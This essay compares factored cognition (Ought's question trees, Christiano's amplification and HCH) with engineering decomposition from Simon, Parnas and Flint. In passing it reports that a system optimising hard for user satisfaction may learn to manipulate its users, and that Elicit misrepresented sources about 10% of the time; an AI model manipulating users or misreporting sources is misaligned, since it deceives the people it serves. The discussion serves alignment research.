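# Factored cognition and the decomposition of engineering tasks

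## Background on dividing up thinking and dividing up products

Factored cognition is the thesis that a group of agents can do complex thinking by combining short, mostly independent subtasks, none of which requires a view of the whole. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Paul Christiano proposed it in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Its best-known form is a 2018 proposal by the research non-profit Ought, in which workers arranged in a tree each work briefly and in isolation. Engineers have a much older practice that looks similar. They divide a car or a computer program into parts so that different people can build and repair them. In 2020, Alex Flint modelled design as construction and factorisation, and suggested that the two practices may be connected. Whether they are depends on what one divides and why.

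### Two watchmakers

The classic argument for building things in parts comes from Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) tells a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep telephoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to take a call, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora has designed his watch so that ten parts make a subassembly that holds together on its own, ten subassemblies make a larger one, and ten of the larger ones make the watch. When he takes a call, he loses only his work on the current subassembly, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

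Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time a maker adds a part. To finish an unbroken run of n parts he must place, on average, this many parts, including the ones that come apart again:

((0.99)^−n − 1) / 0.01

To have n parts standing, the maker must first have n − 1 standing and then add one more. That attempt succeeds 99 times in 100, and a failure sends him back to zero. The expected number of placements for n parts is therefore the expected number for n − 1, plus one, all divided by 0.99. Starting from zero and repeating this step n times gives the formula above. For Tempus, with n = 1,000, the result is about 2.3 million placements. For Hora, with n = 10, it is about 10.6 per run, and he needs 111 runs (a hundred small subassemblies, ten larger ones and the final watch). His total is about 1,170 placements, so Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as long.

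Simon's own figure of about 4,000 is the product of three ratios. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for Tempus's one. Tempus loses about 100 parts at each interruption and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20. And Tempus finishes only 44 attempts in a million where Hora finishes nine in ten, so Tempus needs some 20,000 times as many attempts per finished assembly. *Suggestions for classroom discussion* (Saltzer, 1996), a set of notes for a computer systems course at MIT, credits the computer scientist Nancy Lynch with spotting an error in the calculation, and gives the corrected figure as 1,973. The error is in the ratio of 20, which counts only the parts lost at interruptions. Most of Hora's attempts are uninterrupted, and in each of those he places all ten parts. His average over all attempts is about 9.6 parts, so the ratio should be about 10.5 instead of 20, which accounts for the factor of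 two between Simon's figure and the corrected one.

The slip affects the comparison less than the assumed 1% chance of a call. If the chance is 0.1%, the same formula gives Tempus about 1,720 placements and Hora about 1,116, so Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long. If the telephone never rings, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 placements against Hora's 1,110, because subassemblies save work only when there are interruptions, and joining them takes Hora 110 extra placements.

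Simon thought the parable applied to thinking as well. In problem solving, he argued, a partial result that one can recognise as progress plays the same role as a stable subassembly. His example is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A burglar searching blindly would try, on average, half of the 100^10 combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs about fifty tries per dial, or five hundred altogether. Both safes have ten separate dials, but the separation helps the burglar only if he can tell that one dial is right before the door opens, which the click lets him do.

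### Parts that nearly come apart

Few real systems separate as cleanly as the dials. Simon called the usual case near-decomposability, meaning that the parts of a system interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with one another. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the rest, and in the long run it depends only on their aggregate behavior. His example was heat in a perfectly insulated building, where good walls separate the rooms and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Within hours the cubicles in each room reach the same temperature, so an observer needs only one thermometer per room, though the rooms still differ. Within days the whole building is at one temperature.

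Two cooks sharing one oven illustrate the remaining terms. One is making a roast and the other a gratin. Their work is nearly decomposable because trimming the meat does not affect slicing the potatoes, and over the whole evening each cook needs to know little about the other's dish except when it will be in the oven and at what temperature. Each dish is a module, a part of the whole for which somebody has separate responsibility. An interface is what one part of a system may assume about another, such as the agreement that the oven will be free from six o'clock and at 180 degrees. Coupling is the degree to which changing one part forces changes in others. The dishes are coupled through the oven, so if the first cook decides to roast at 220 degrees, the second must change the gratin recipe.

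A second oven would remove that coupling. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, a study of how everyday surroundings keep tasks from interfering, Agre and Horswill (1997) observed that people mostly deal with such conflicts this way. A screwdriver is free again as soon as the screw is in, but a bowl or a burner is needed for one dish for a while, and a household tends to own enough of them that nobody has to schedule their use. Interfaces can also connect people who never meet. On The Innovation Show, the management scholar Kim Clark gave the example of frying pans that fit a stove's burners.

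The standard treatment of decomposition in software is David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972). Parnas defined a module as an assignment of responsibility rather than a piece of code, and he used a small program to show how much the choice of modules matters. The program takes a list of lines, forms every version of each line that results from moving words one at a time from the front to the back, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. One way to divide it follows the order of processing, with separate modules for reading, shifting, sorting and printing. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides a design decision from the others. For instance, only one module depends on how the computer stores the lines, and the others get characters from it by calling a few named functions.

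Both programs work, but if the programmer changes how the lines are stored, every module has to change in the version that follows the order of processing, because they all read the same tables directly. In the alternative, only the storage module changes. Parnas pointed out that the two versions could conceivably be identical once assembled and running. The coupling he described is in the representation that people read, divide and alter, so inspecting only the running program would not reveal it.

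Simon held that most complex things are nearly decomposable, since the ones with stable intermediate stages have had time to form. But he conceded that people may simply fail to notice or understand the ones that are not. Saltzer offers the weather as a possible example. In his view, meteorologists model it as a hierarchy because that makes the model tractable, not because the model is good.

### Why alignment researchers took up decomposition

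Baldwin and Clark (2006) write in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* that engineers generally divide a design into modules to keep its complexity manageable, let people work in parallel, and accommodate future uncertainty. Alignment researchers worried instead about how people could judge the work of a system more capable than themselves.

Training a machine learning system requires some signal of how well it is doing. The rules supply this signal in Go, and a person can supply it for labelling photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, which no single person can perform or understand well enough to assess. One option is to train on a measurable proxy, such as reported user satisfaction, the paper's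 example, but a system that optimises hard for satisfaction may learn to manipulate its users. Another is to wait years to see how things turn out, which makes training very slow.

Their proposal keeps the person as judge but gives them smaller questions to answer. For example, a person asked outright which of two designs for a city's public transport is better can offer little more than a snap judgement. But the question divides into usefulness, cost and risk. Cost divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and construction cost leads to the question of what comparable projects cost, which someone can research and check. The person then combines the answers, using both facts and value judgements, such as how to weigh a benefit to one group of passengers against a saving for everybody.

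All this assumes that people can judge a short piece of work more easily than the output of a system more capable than they are. Ought's *Factored Cognition* contrasts supervising the steps of reasoning with supervising only the final result. A related 2018 plan was to train AI assistants to help a user evaluate other AI systems, and the summary in *New safety research agenda* makes the hope explicitly conditional: "If evaluation is easier than behavior". The assumption is as much about people as about machines, and it might hold for transport budgets but fail elsewhere.

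Two operations, amplification and distillation, turn the idea into a training method. Amplification makes an agent more capable by letting it delegate subtasks to copies of itself or to other agents. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which a human answers a question with access to a model. Distillation trains a fast model to imitate that slow group of cooperating agents.

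The human answers questions with the model's help, the model learns to copy the answers, and the two steps repeat. At first the model answers at random, so the human is in effect working alone, and the model learns the simple answers that the human can give unaided. The human can then break slightly harder questions into simple ones that the model can answer, and the model learns the answers to the harder questions in turn. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates the behaviour of an enormous team of copies of the human.

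Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model had to find where an item ends up after up to 64 repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. The decomposition halves the number of shuffles: a question about 40 shuffles becomes a question about the first 20, then another about the next 20, starting from that result. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. Direct training used tens of millions of these answers, while the new method consulted its source of decompositions only about 6,000 to 24,000 times per task. However, that source was a hand-written algorithm standing in for the human. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments don't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, so the result supports the training loop but neither supports nor undermines the thesis about thinking.

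Their standard for a useful division is also much lower than a watchmaker's. They accept that solving pieces independently can be far less efficient than considering a problem as a whole. They can still learn from a group of ten copies that does only 10% better than one copy.

### Three questions

It is easy, with Hora in mind, to run together three questions that have separate answers.

Hora's watch and Parnas's program are both products that can be divided. The watch can be built from parts that stay together on their own, and the program can be split in at least two ways, one of which makes it much easier to change later.

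Hora's watch doesn't show whether several workers can divide the work of making a product built from parts, because Hora made every subassembly himself and presumably knew the whole design. Parnas's program shows how the answer can depend on the choice of interface. When the modules follow the order of processing, the groups writing them must first design the shared tables together, which Parnas expected to be a major part of the job. When each module hides a decision, the groups need to agree on little more than the names of some functions and the kind of data each one takes, so they can start working independently much sooner. Dividing the work also doesn't have to result in a divided product. Christiano and colleagues discard the decomposition after training, and they expect that the finished model may treat a problem holistically.

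Simon does not ask whether several workers can share the work of finding the division, since his Hora has the right design from the start. According to Saltzer's notes, the correct hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of wrong ones that look equally plausible. Parnas believed, based on small experiments, that most programmers would propose roughly the division he thought inferior. In the puzzles of Christiano and colleagues, the hand-written algorithm supplied the division.

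They hope a sophisticated model might one day take over proposing useful subquestions, and they suggest it may be possible to split a question about a hundred-page design document without reading all hundred pages. The strong form of factored cognition depends on something like this being true, because if one mind has to absorb the entire problem before anyone can divide it, that mind has already done much of the hard thinking.

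## Ought's 2018 proposal for a tree of short, isolated workers

In Ought's scheme, each worker gets one question and about fifteen minutes, then leaves the pool for good, so no single worker can absorb the whole problem. The factored cognition thesis is a claim about how much these workers could do together, and its versions differ greatly in strength.

### How strong a claim

Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* gives the most exact version of the proposal. It describes a worker, H, who studied computer science at college, wants to help, and has no other special knowledge. She sits at a terminal for fifteen minutes, reads one piece of text and types another. Since she never comes back, one can treat her as a function from text to text. An algorithm f takes a task x and a number n, combines ordinary computation with up to n calls to H, and returns an answer. The question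 is whether there is a simple f such that, for every task x and every rival method g, some number of calls makes f's answer at least as good as g's.

The same f must work for all tasks, and it must be simple, because otherwise its author could write the solutions into it. The number of calls can depend on the task and the rival, and it can be astronomical, so a method that needed a billion workers to match one good engineer would still pass.

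Ought concedes that this question isn't precise, because judging which of two answers to a complex task is better is itself a hard cognitive task. It instead asks informally whether short, mostly context-free tasks can add up to a solution for "any cognitive problem at arbitrarily high quality". Ought thinks it reasonable to expect that they can't. If they could, H and f would match every institution and tool that humanity might ever develop, and people who never learn a subject could together do whatever now takes years of learning.

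In a May 2018 talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller started with a weaker question, whether the scheme could match one person working over time on "essentially all important tasks". He then asked whether larger budgets would let it outperform every other systematic approach. An even weaker claim is that many useful tasks can be done this way, even if some can't. A single task on which every attempt failed would refute the strongest version but not this one. Many successes on easy tasks would support this weakest version without providing much evidence for the strongest.

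All the versions assume that workers are well motivated and share the same background knowledge, which removes much of what makes real organisations hard to run. They are also all about capability. Stuhlmüller wrote in a later comment on his talk that factored cognition is "not an approach to alignment on its own", because one would still need a way to use it to train aligned agents. He hoped that any bad outcome would have to come about through a series of steps that people had endorsed, which he called far from a guarantee.

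In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. If good people operate the elements of a computer but none of them understands the program, their goodness can't affect what the program does. Christiano, whose replies appear alongside, agreed. He planned to start with weak agents that aren't pursuing anything harmful and combine them in ways that add capability without introducing a harmful aim.

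### One worker, one question

In the scheme Stuhlmüller described, each worker has a workspace that shows a single question. She can reply, make notes on a scratchpad, or ask sub-questions, which go to other workers with their own workspaces. If they ask sub-questions too, the questions form a tree. Each workspace has a budget that the worker can divide among her sub-questions, which limits the size of the tree.

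Multiplication was one of his examples. Suppose the question at the top is 437 × 26 and the budget is nine workspaces. The first worker uses one and gives four to each of two sub-questions:

- 437 × 26: asks for 437 × 20 and 437 × 6, then adds 8,740 + 2,622 = 11,362
  - 437 × 20: asks for 400 × 20, 30 × 20 and 7 × 20, then adds 8,000 + 600 + 140 = 8,740
  - 437 × 6: asks for 400 × 6, 30 × 6 and 7 × 6, then adds 2,400 + 180 + 42 = 2,622

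The worker who gets 7 × 6 has a self-contained subtask, which she can solve without knowing the larger task. She doesn't know about the 437, and the worker at the top never sees the 42. If 7 × 6 comes up again in another tree, the system can reuse the recorded answer instead of giving the problem to another worker.

Workers are isolated so that the record shows what each decision was based on. Someone who works on a problem for a month forms impressions that she couldn't list, and they influence what she does next. An isolated worker sees only a question and the answers to her own sub-questions, so apart from her general knowledge, everything that bears on her decision is on the screen. A machine learning system can therefore learn from pairs of what a worker saw and what she did. Stuhlmüller acknowledged that this changes how people think. He wanted to capture a way of reasoning that people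 would endorse, which may differ from how they ordinarily reason.

Many questions involve more text than workers can pass to each other directly. A question about why a novel's protagonist crashed the car may require the whole novel, and the answer to another question may be a long essay. So workers can pass pointers, which are references to objects stored elsewhere, and open only the parts they need. A worker can even apply an instruction she hasn't read to each item of a list she hasn't read, by passing on pointers to both. Pointers let her handle material far too large to understand in fifteen minutes, but they don't give her more time to understand it.

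437 × 6 is clearly a subproblem of 437 × 26, and "think about 437 × 26 for another minute" clearly isn't, but the reason is harder to state. Rafael Harth's *Hiding Complexity* proposes measuring the length of the solution, meaning whatever one has learned that matters for the larger problem. In his example of choosing a chess move, a player who thinks about the position for an hour comes away with ideas about many different moves and probably no way to summarise them. A player who examines one bishop move may conclude that it is terrible, and can then forget the details of the analysis.

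Harth himself compares this to software. If a team has to write 300,000 lines of a 900,000-line program, and two short interfaces contain everything it needs to know about the rest, its job is only slightly harder than writing a separate 300,000-line program. So a good subquestion hides complexity much as one of Parnas's modules does.

The measure covers only the answer. An isolated worker also needs a question that is short, or at least quick to understand. "Is this bracket strong enough?" has a one-word answer, but if the loads on the bracket depend on the design of the whole machine, explaining the question may take longer than the worker's fifteen minutes.

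### Running a program and finding one

Workers in a question tree can carry out any algorithm. Stuhlmüller gave the example of summing a list, where each worker removes the first number and passes on the rest. In the same way, workers can follow the rules of a programming language one expression at a time, so they can run any program written in it.

Derek Elkins, a programmer at Ought, tested this in late 2018 with a prototype that stores human actions and reuses them. He worked through two tiny expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal notation that can express any program. Using the stored steps, the software could then evaluate all later expressions unaided, including some that compute powers and some whose evaluation never finishes.

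This result is real but limited, since a clerk with a rulebook, a pencil and unlimited paper can also run any program, given long enough. Stuhlmüller acknowledged the limit himself, saying that if the tree fails on a problem, it will be because its workers couldn't come up with the right program by composing short tasks. In the multiplication example, the program was long multiplication, which the worker at the top had learned at school, so nobody in the tree had to invent it.

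His remedy was to delegate the search for a program too. Before splitting a problem, a worker can ask "What approach should we take?" and then ask for the result of carrying out that approach. For 437 × 26, a hurried answer to the first question might be to split 26 into 20 and 6. With a larger budget, somebody might notice that 437 × 25 is a quarter of 43,700, which reduces the calculation to 10,925 + 437. Workers can also ask how best to look for approaches, and so on. Ought even considered handling the scheduling this way, with workers in the tree answering questions about which workspace to show to which user next.

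With meta-questions, the first worker needn't already know the best way to divide the problem. But whoever answers them also has fifteen minutes and no memory of earlier work, so it must be possible to find a good approach through short, isolated steps. Asking about approaches to finding approaches only moves the same requirement up a level. Stuhlmüller thought meta-reasoning was in some ways the most important of his examples, and admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the others, which mostly showed how to split one particular problem. He wrote that solving problems far beyond the people in the tree would in effect require specifying general algorithms for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seemed harder to get right.

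### The size of the tree

Ought introduces the idea with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question about an unfamiliar field of physics, and can delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of herself whose answers arrive immediately. Each copy also gets a hundred assistants, and so on. Five levels down, there are 100^5, or ten billion, workers. Even if everyone has only two assistants, the number of workers doubles with each level.

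Automating most of the work doesn't help much, because even if software did 90% of the tasks on that fifth level, a billion would remain. Stuhlmüller concluded that one has to automate whole branches, and he relied on Christiano's distillation to do so.

A tree of three workers has one person with two assistants. After one round of distillation, a model that imitates all three replaces each assistant. There are still three workers, but each assistant now answers like a team of three, so the tree behaves like a tree of seven. After another round it behaves like a tree of fifteen, and after 98 rounds like a tree of about 10^30. The work grows with the number of rounds, while the size of the imitated tree grows exponentially. This is why Ought was willing to consider breakdowns that would take an absurd amount of work to carry out in full, such as working out the meaning of a sentence from every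 possible pair of its phrases.

The arithmetic assumes that the model copies each tree perfectly. Stuhlmüller expected that this would require much better machine learning in rich domains than existed in May 2018, and that in some domains it would almost certainly not be possible. The finished system also has to be efficient, even if the imagined tree is wasteful, because it must compete with systems that other people build by less careful methods. Christiano told Yudkowsky that a finished system even ten times slower than its competitors would be almost totally doomed.

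Because the trained model doesn't keep the tree's steps, its reasoning is also harder to inspect. A commenter on the talk (Ought 2018) argued that the procedure was circular, because Ought broke reasoning into small steps to avoid the difficulty of teaching aligned reasoning from questions and final answers, yet ended up training on them. The commenter added that a few experts reasoning normally could supply those more cheaply. The objection looks sound for questions that one person can answer, but the commenter granted that splitting a question nobody can answer alone at least produces an answer to train on. Stuhlmüller accepted that one would then want to verify the trained model, perhaps by inspecting its internal workings.

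Christiano calls the ideal that all this training approximates HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". The acronym contains itself because each person in HCH answers questions with the help of people who have the same kind of help. Each person thinks only briefly, but their combined thinking time may be enormous. Christiano accepts that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for as long as she likes. He doesn't consider this a strong objection, because he expects humans to converge eventually on good enough answers, even when each has only a short time.

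That expectation is close to the strong thesis, and it requires both that a good breakdown exist for every question and that the people in HCH find it. Later in the series that includes *Hiding Complexity*, Harth says they probably wouldn't, because people usually get better at dividing up a subject as they learn more, and nobody in HCH has time to learn. A tree of 10^30 workers might make up for this by trying vast numbers of breakdowns, but its reasoning would then look nothing like a person's.

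### Concepts that take weeks to learn

The scheme seemed to Stuhlmüller particularly hard to apply to problems for which people normally learn concepts over an extended period. His example is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. By the time a student reaches it, she has spent weeks on easier exercises and learned the ideas and habits she needs to solve it. A worker with fifteen minutes hasn't learned them, and the next worker won't have either. Referring a worker to the first half of the book doesn't help if she can't read it in time.

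He tentatively suggested that workers could translate the relevant parts of the book into explicit structures representing what each proposition means, so that other workers could ask whether one proposition implies another, but he wasn't sure how to do it. He also pointed out that this resembled "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the earlier attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. He said that Ought was trying to succeed where that attempt had failed, and that Ought's main advantage was being able to plan computations that nobody would ever run in full.

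Harth's measure shows where the difficulty lies. Much of the first half of a textbook can be put in a short form. A theorem, for example, can be stated in a line or two, and a stranger can use it without having followed the proof. The student's sense of which theorem to try can't be stated that briefly, and a tree of workers without it may have to try them all.

Yudkowsky posed a harder version of the problem, in which each agent lives for one day, starts out knowing only arithmetic, and is bright enough to understand algebra by the evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about how the slope of the error changes. He picked it because, although a second derivative can be explained as acceleration, he thought no metaphor would help somebody without calculus understand Hessian-free optimisation well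 enough to design with it. He also ruled out having the agents blindly operate a computer running some other intelligence, since the understanding would then belong to the program.

Christiano answered that the obvious way to settle the dispute was to run an experiment. He wouldn't use this exact task, because developing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but he believed the approach could do things that seemed even harder to him. He thought they disagreed about how far cognitive work can be decomposed, and he hoped to find simple tasks where their predictions would differ.

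In the comments below the exchange, one commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists with a week each, working one after another, could replace a single scientist working for a year. The commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one who had a week, even though they would have about ten thousand times as much total time. A week may be long enough to learn what the others have found and add to it, but in ten minutes nobody ever holds a whole theory, and the workers become "human transistors".

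The scheme's defender replied that people can divide a theory as well as the work on it. One worker handles constraint A, another handles constraint B, and a third reasons about whatever satisfies both without knowing the details of either. Another comment in support was that people can distribute whatever they can formalise, and that intuition quickly reaches the conclusions that formal reasoning would reach slowly. That may be right in principle, but "slowly" could mean trying more possibilities than even a distilled tree could cover. The defender also conceded that if someone has learned a skill and can use it only by holding a whole scientific hypothesis in her head, short questions won't draw it out, and the tree has to rebuild it from scratch. The textbook exercise may well be a case of this.

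One defender in the comments was optimistic about seeing good demonstrations on tasks of this kind "within something like 1-2 years". When someone asked two years later whether they had appeared, the defender replied that there had been reasonable progress on easier physics questions, but that it was "much slower than I had hoped".

### From human workers to language models

In late 2018 Ought ran two kinds of experiment, one with programmers working in relay and one with question trees. For the question trees, it held seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, the questions came from the reading comprehension part of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and participants generally had 90 seconds per workspace.

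Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the tree at least one to two hours, so most attempts ran out of time. Ought also found that the 90-second limit made people frantic, and became more hopeful about limiting how much text each workspace could send and receive, for example to 400 characters. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, but doubted that the experiments had reached the hard core of the problem.

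That doubt seems justified. An SAT passage is short enough for anyone to read, and it requires no concepts that the participants didn't already know. So the sessions are mainly evidence about the weakest version of the thesis. They suggest that splitting up a task is possible but takes much longer. Soon afterwards, Ought switched from experiments on dividing up a task to experiments on dividing up the evaluation of an answer.

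Ought's later project, Elicit, replaced the human workers with language models. Elicit is a research assistant that uses the scientific literature to answer questions, and Stuhlmüller called it "our bet on the compositional approach". His examples of its subtasks were brainstorming subquestions, finding the most relevant papers for each, answering each subquestion from a paper's abstract, and summarising the answers.

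He still wanted steps that don't share the larger context, for much the same reason as in 2018. A step that receives only its own inputs can't draw on reasoning that nobody has recorded. However, isolation doesn't make the steps accurate. He put the system's misrepresentations of its sources at about 10%, after training meant to reduce them, and called that "obviously still unacceptable".

By this point, Stuhlmüller's claim for the approach had become conditional. He wrote that if decomposition scales no worse than training a system end to end on final results, it could offer a safer route to powerful AI. In the 2018 proposal, the worker at the top was supposed to work out how to divide the task, or ask other workers to do so. Ought's September 2022 tutorial instead teaches people to write the division as a program, called a recipe. Stuhlmüller expected AI assistants to do more of the dividing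 over time.

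## Flint's 2020 model of design as construction and factorisation

Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) starts from the things engineers make, whereas Stuhlmüller and Christiano started from thinking and asked how to divide it. A mechanic can take a car apart and understand it piece by piece, but nobody can do this with a trained neural network. Flint argues that this is because engineers have two very different ways of solving a problem, and only one of them produces parts that people can understand.

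### Two ways to get a sorting program

In what Flint calls search, an engineer writes an objective function that scores any candidate, then sets up a process that tries many candidates and keeps whichever scores best. Training a neural network is a search. The computer scores the current network, calculates which small change to its parameters would improve the score, makes the change and repeats. In design, people build something gradually from materials they understand, and they end up with both the thing and an account of how it works. His examples of design include bridges, air conditioners and sandcastles.

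By 2020, search had produced a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which nobody knew how to design. Search could also make use of every increase in computing power. Design was still limited by the speed of human thought, though coding agents have since begun to change that.

Flint compares the two on a problem that both can solve. Suppose a programmer needs to sort lists of integers from smallest to largest, has never heard of a sorting algorithm, and needs every answer to be correct. She could train a network under nearly ideal conditions, since she knows exactly what a sorted list is, can generate unlimited examples, and knows the full range of possible inputs. But even if the network passes every test, she has little reason to be confident that it will correctly sort longer lists or larger integers than those she tested.

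To be sure of the network, Flint would watch how it processed examples, write informal program text for the pieces he understood, and try to assemble these fragments into an algorithm he could check. Someone who writes the program by hand has already done most of this. Flint doesn't say which algorithm he has in mind, but merge sort shows the difference. It splits a list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. A list of one number is already sorted. If the program sorts short lists correctly, and merging two sorted lists always gives a sorted list, then it also sorts lists twice as long. So if the merging is correct, the program sorts lists of every length, including lengths nobody has tested.

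The example did not persuade Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher. He commented that he would pick a network that had passed several million tests over a human sorter, as long as the real inputs resembled the tests. He thought it would be better still to have a system in which one wrong output isn't a catastrophe. Flint replied that humans are terrible at sorting numbers, so beating them was a low bar, and that it is extremely hard to build software that tolerates the failure of something so basic. A programmer would also have to doubt the function that appends an item to a list, and even arithmetic.

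Shah answered that society already accepts the human standard for nuclear reactors and factories. His main objection was that the example got its emotional force from an artificial rule that many beings die unless every output is correct. He thought a system that relied on a person to sort perfectly should be redesigned, and so should one that relied on a network to do so.

Flint conceded that the rule was unrealistic and made a narrower claim that some conditions must hold at every moment. For example, no action by an AI system can be allowed to push the atmosphere's temperature outside a survivable range. He argued that being confident of such a condition requires understanding how the system works inside. Shah accepted that such conditions exist but doubted that they are much like sorting. He reasoned that an AI system wouldn't rethink its motives before every small action, so he expected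 a flaw in those motives to appear as gradual drift or in some strange situation.

Flint's point about tests still holds after this exchange, since no set of tests covers every list. But sorting is an odd example for showing that trust requires understanding. Another commenter pointed out that a formal proof that the code sorts would give certainty even to someone who couldn't follow the code. Such proofs are possible only where people can state exactly what success means, as they can with sorting.

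### Stories, layers and glue

Flint calls a story about an artifact helpful if the story is both simple and accurate. A simple story is easy for a human to grasp, though not necessarily short. A collection of linked database tables may take a long time to specify, but people understand it readily because it resembles things they already know. Newcomers to abstract algebra struggle with the concept of a ring even though its definition is short. A story is accurate if people can treat the artifact as being as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. The story can leave things out, but it should indicate, as far as possible, where it is imprecise. People also need the story to build larger things out of the artifact, so it has to do more than predict the artifact's behaviour.

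An abstraction layer is an artifact together with a helpful story about it. Someone building a shed thinks of a two-by-four as a piece of wood that is strong enough for the frame and that she can cut to any length or at an angle, but can't bend. She doesn't need to know how the mill cut it or how the shop priced it. A programmer who uses Postgres, a database program, adds rows to tables and later gets them back without having to think about where the bits are in the computer's memory.

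A comprehensible artifact is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artifacts, joined by only a limited amount of construction, called the glue. In merge sort, the merging function is a part with its own story (two sorted lists go in and one comes out), and the glue is the few lines that halve the list and pass the sorted halves to that function. A car is comprehensible in this sense because the engine has a story and so do the engine's parts, while a tree is still not comprehensible after centuries of study.

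The network that labels cats and dogs falls between the two, because it is an abstraction layer but not a comprehensible artifact. It has a helpful story, which is that it takes a picture and returns a label with a probability, and a programmer can use it in a larger program on that basis. But nobody knows how to divide it into parts with helpful stories of their own.

Some glue always remains, because the division has to end in machinery that does actual work. Flint limits the glue in each layer so that a person can check the layer's story without understanding more than a fixed amount at once. Without this limit, the definition would admate almost anything. One commenter observed that an ordinary neural network consists of understandable components, simple matrices with a simple function between them. Nobody can follow how the millions of numbers interact, and in Flint's terms that interaction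 is an enormous amount of glue.

Flint doesn't say how much glue is too much, which presumably depends on the reader. When a commenter asked what Isaac Newton would have made of a pile of smartphones, Flint replied that comprehensibility is a property of an artifact together with its documentation. He thought Newton could learn what he needed in less than thirty years, because some people understand smartphones by the age of thirty after starting with no more knowledge of them than Newton had. Ought's workers have fifteen minutes, so an artifact can be comprehensible in Flint's sense and still be far beyond any single worker in a question tree.

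### The loop

In Flint's model, construction is putting existing materials together to make something that works. Factorisation is rearranging the result into parts that each have a simple, accurate description. Designers alternate between the two. When Flint starts a software project, he often writes everything inside one function for a while. He might write code that calls a remote service and prints the response, to find out things that aren't in the documentation. Once this works, he moves pieces of it into smaller functions, each with a short note on what it does, how it handles errors and what kind of data it returns. Then he goes back to construction, using the new functions as materials.

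Construction gives Flint evidence about what he is working with, and factorisation lets him forget most of the details. One of his examples is code for gradient descent, a method of finding a function's lowest point by taking repeated steps downhill. The code can be long and subtle, but after factorising it, he only has to remember that he supplies a function and a starting point and gets the lowest point back.

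A designer makes the artifact as well as describing it, so she can shape it to suit the description. She can reject designs that would work well but that nobody could explain, whereas a botanist has to take a tree as it is. Flint thinks this is why people have built search engines with billions of lines of code in a few years, while they are still working out how trees function. He also suspects that trees are far more sophisticated, which makes the comparison of speeds hard to interpret.

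The loop can fail in two ways, one of which is too little factorisation. The program then resembles a house where electricians keep adding cables and never remove the old ones, until anyone tracing them forgets the first before reaching the last. Programmers forget how their code works, misuse it and introduce bugs. Eventually they give up on understanding it and work by trial and error. Flint suggests in a footnote that their work has then become search, and that this makes it dull and painful.

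The opposite failure occurs when a software company divides a system before building any of it. The team invents an elaborate set of layers for a problem it doesn't yet understand, and starts implementing them. Flint attributes both failures to a limit on how much complexity people can hold in their heads. The people in the house full of cables can't keep track of what is already there, while the team at the company can't accurately picture what it is about to build. The team therefore bases its division of the system on stories that are wrong.

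He names no companies or projects, so this is one programmer's judgement. If it is right, it poses some difficulty for the question tree, because the worker at the top has to start dividing a question before anyone has worked on it. She can ask one sub-question, look at the answer and then divide the rest differently, but she has little time to learn from the answers.

### A Go script and nine teams of engineers

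In an appendix, Flint describes how he wrote a small script in the programming language Go to set up projects on Google's cloud platform. The work took about five hours over three days. Every ten minutes he stopped and noted what he was working on, how he knew to work on it, and how he was going about it. The script was meant to read a file containing a project's name, ID and billing account and a list of services to switch on, then make the necessary calls to Google's APIs.

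Most of the work was construction. Google's libraries already made the calls short, and Flint saw no reason to add more layers. He also wanted to get the whole script working before tidying it, in case some obstacle forced him to abandon it. One exception was a polling loop, which he quickly moved into its own function because the code was complicated and its purpose was easy to describe. Google takes a while to create a project, so the loop has to keep checking whether the operation has finished, report success or an error, and give up after a time limit.

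At one point a call kept returning the error code 403, "Forbidden". This code conventionally indicates a permissions problem, so Flint spent some time changing how the script logged in. But Google's service also returned 403 when he asked about a project that didn't exist yet. He had applied a familiar story about error codes to an API it didn't fit, without reading the documentation. He found the mistake by making the half-finished script print the response and exit, then trying the IDs of projects that did and didn't exist.

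He was also learning what he wanted. While writing the code to read the configuration file, he settled the file's exact layout, and while writing the billing calls, he decided what should happen when the file named no billing account. In a search, by contrast, somebody has to specify the objective at the start.

The work felt to Flint much more like following recipes he already knew than like optimisation. He is cautious about that impression because the job involved many API calls and almost no algorithmic difficulty, he had been forming a rough plan for about a year, and his brain might have been searching without his noticing. Since the record covers one programmer observing himself on one small job, with a theory already in mind, it can show that the events in the theory sometimes happen but not how common they are. It also contains too little factorisation to illustrate much alternation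 between construction and factorisation, perhaps because a five-hour script with one user doesn't need much.

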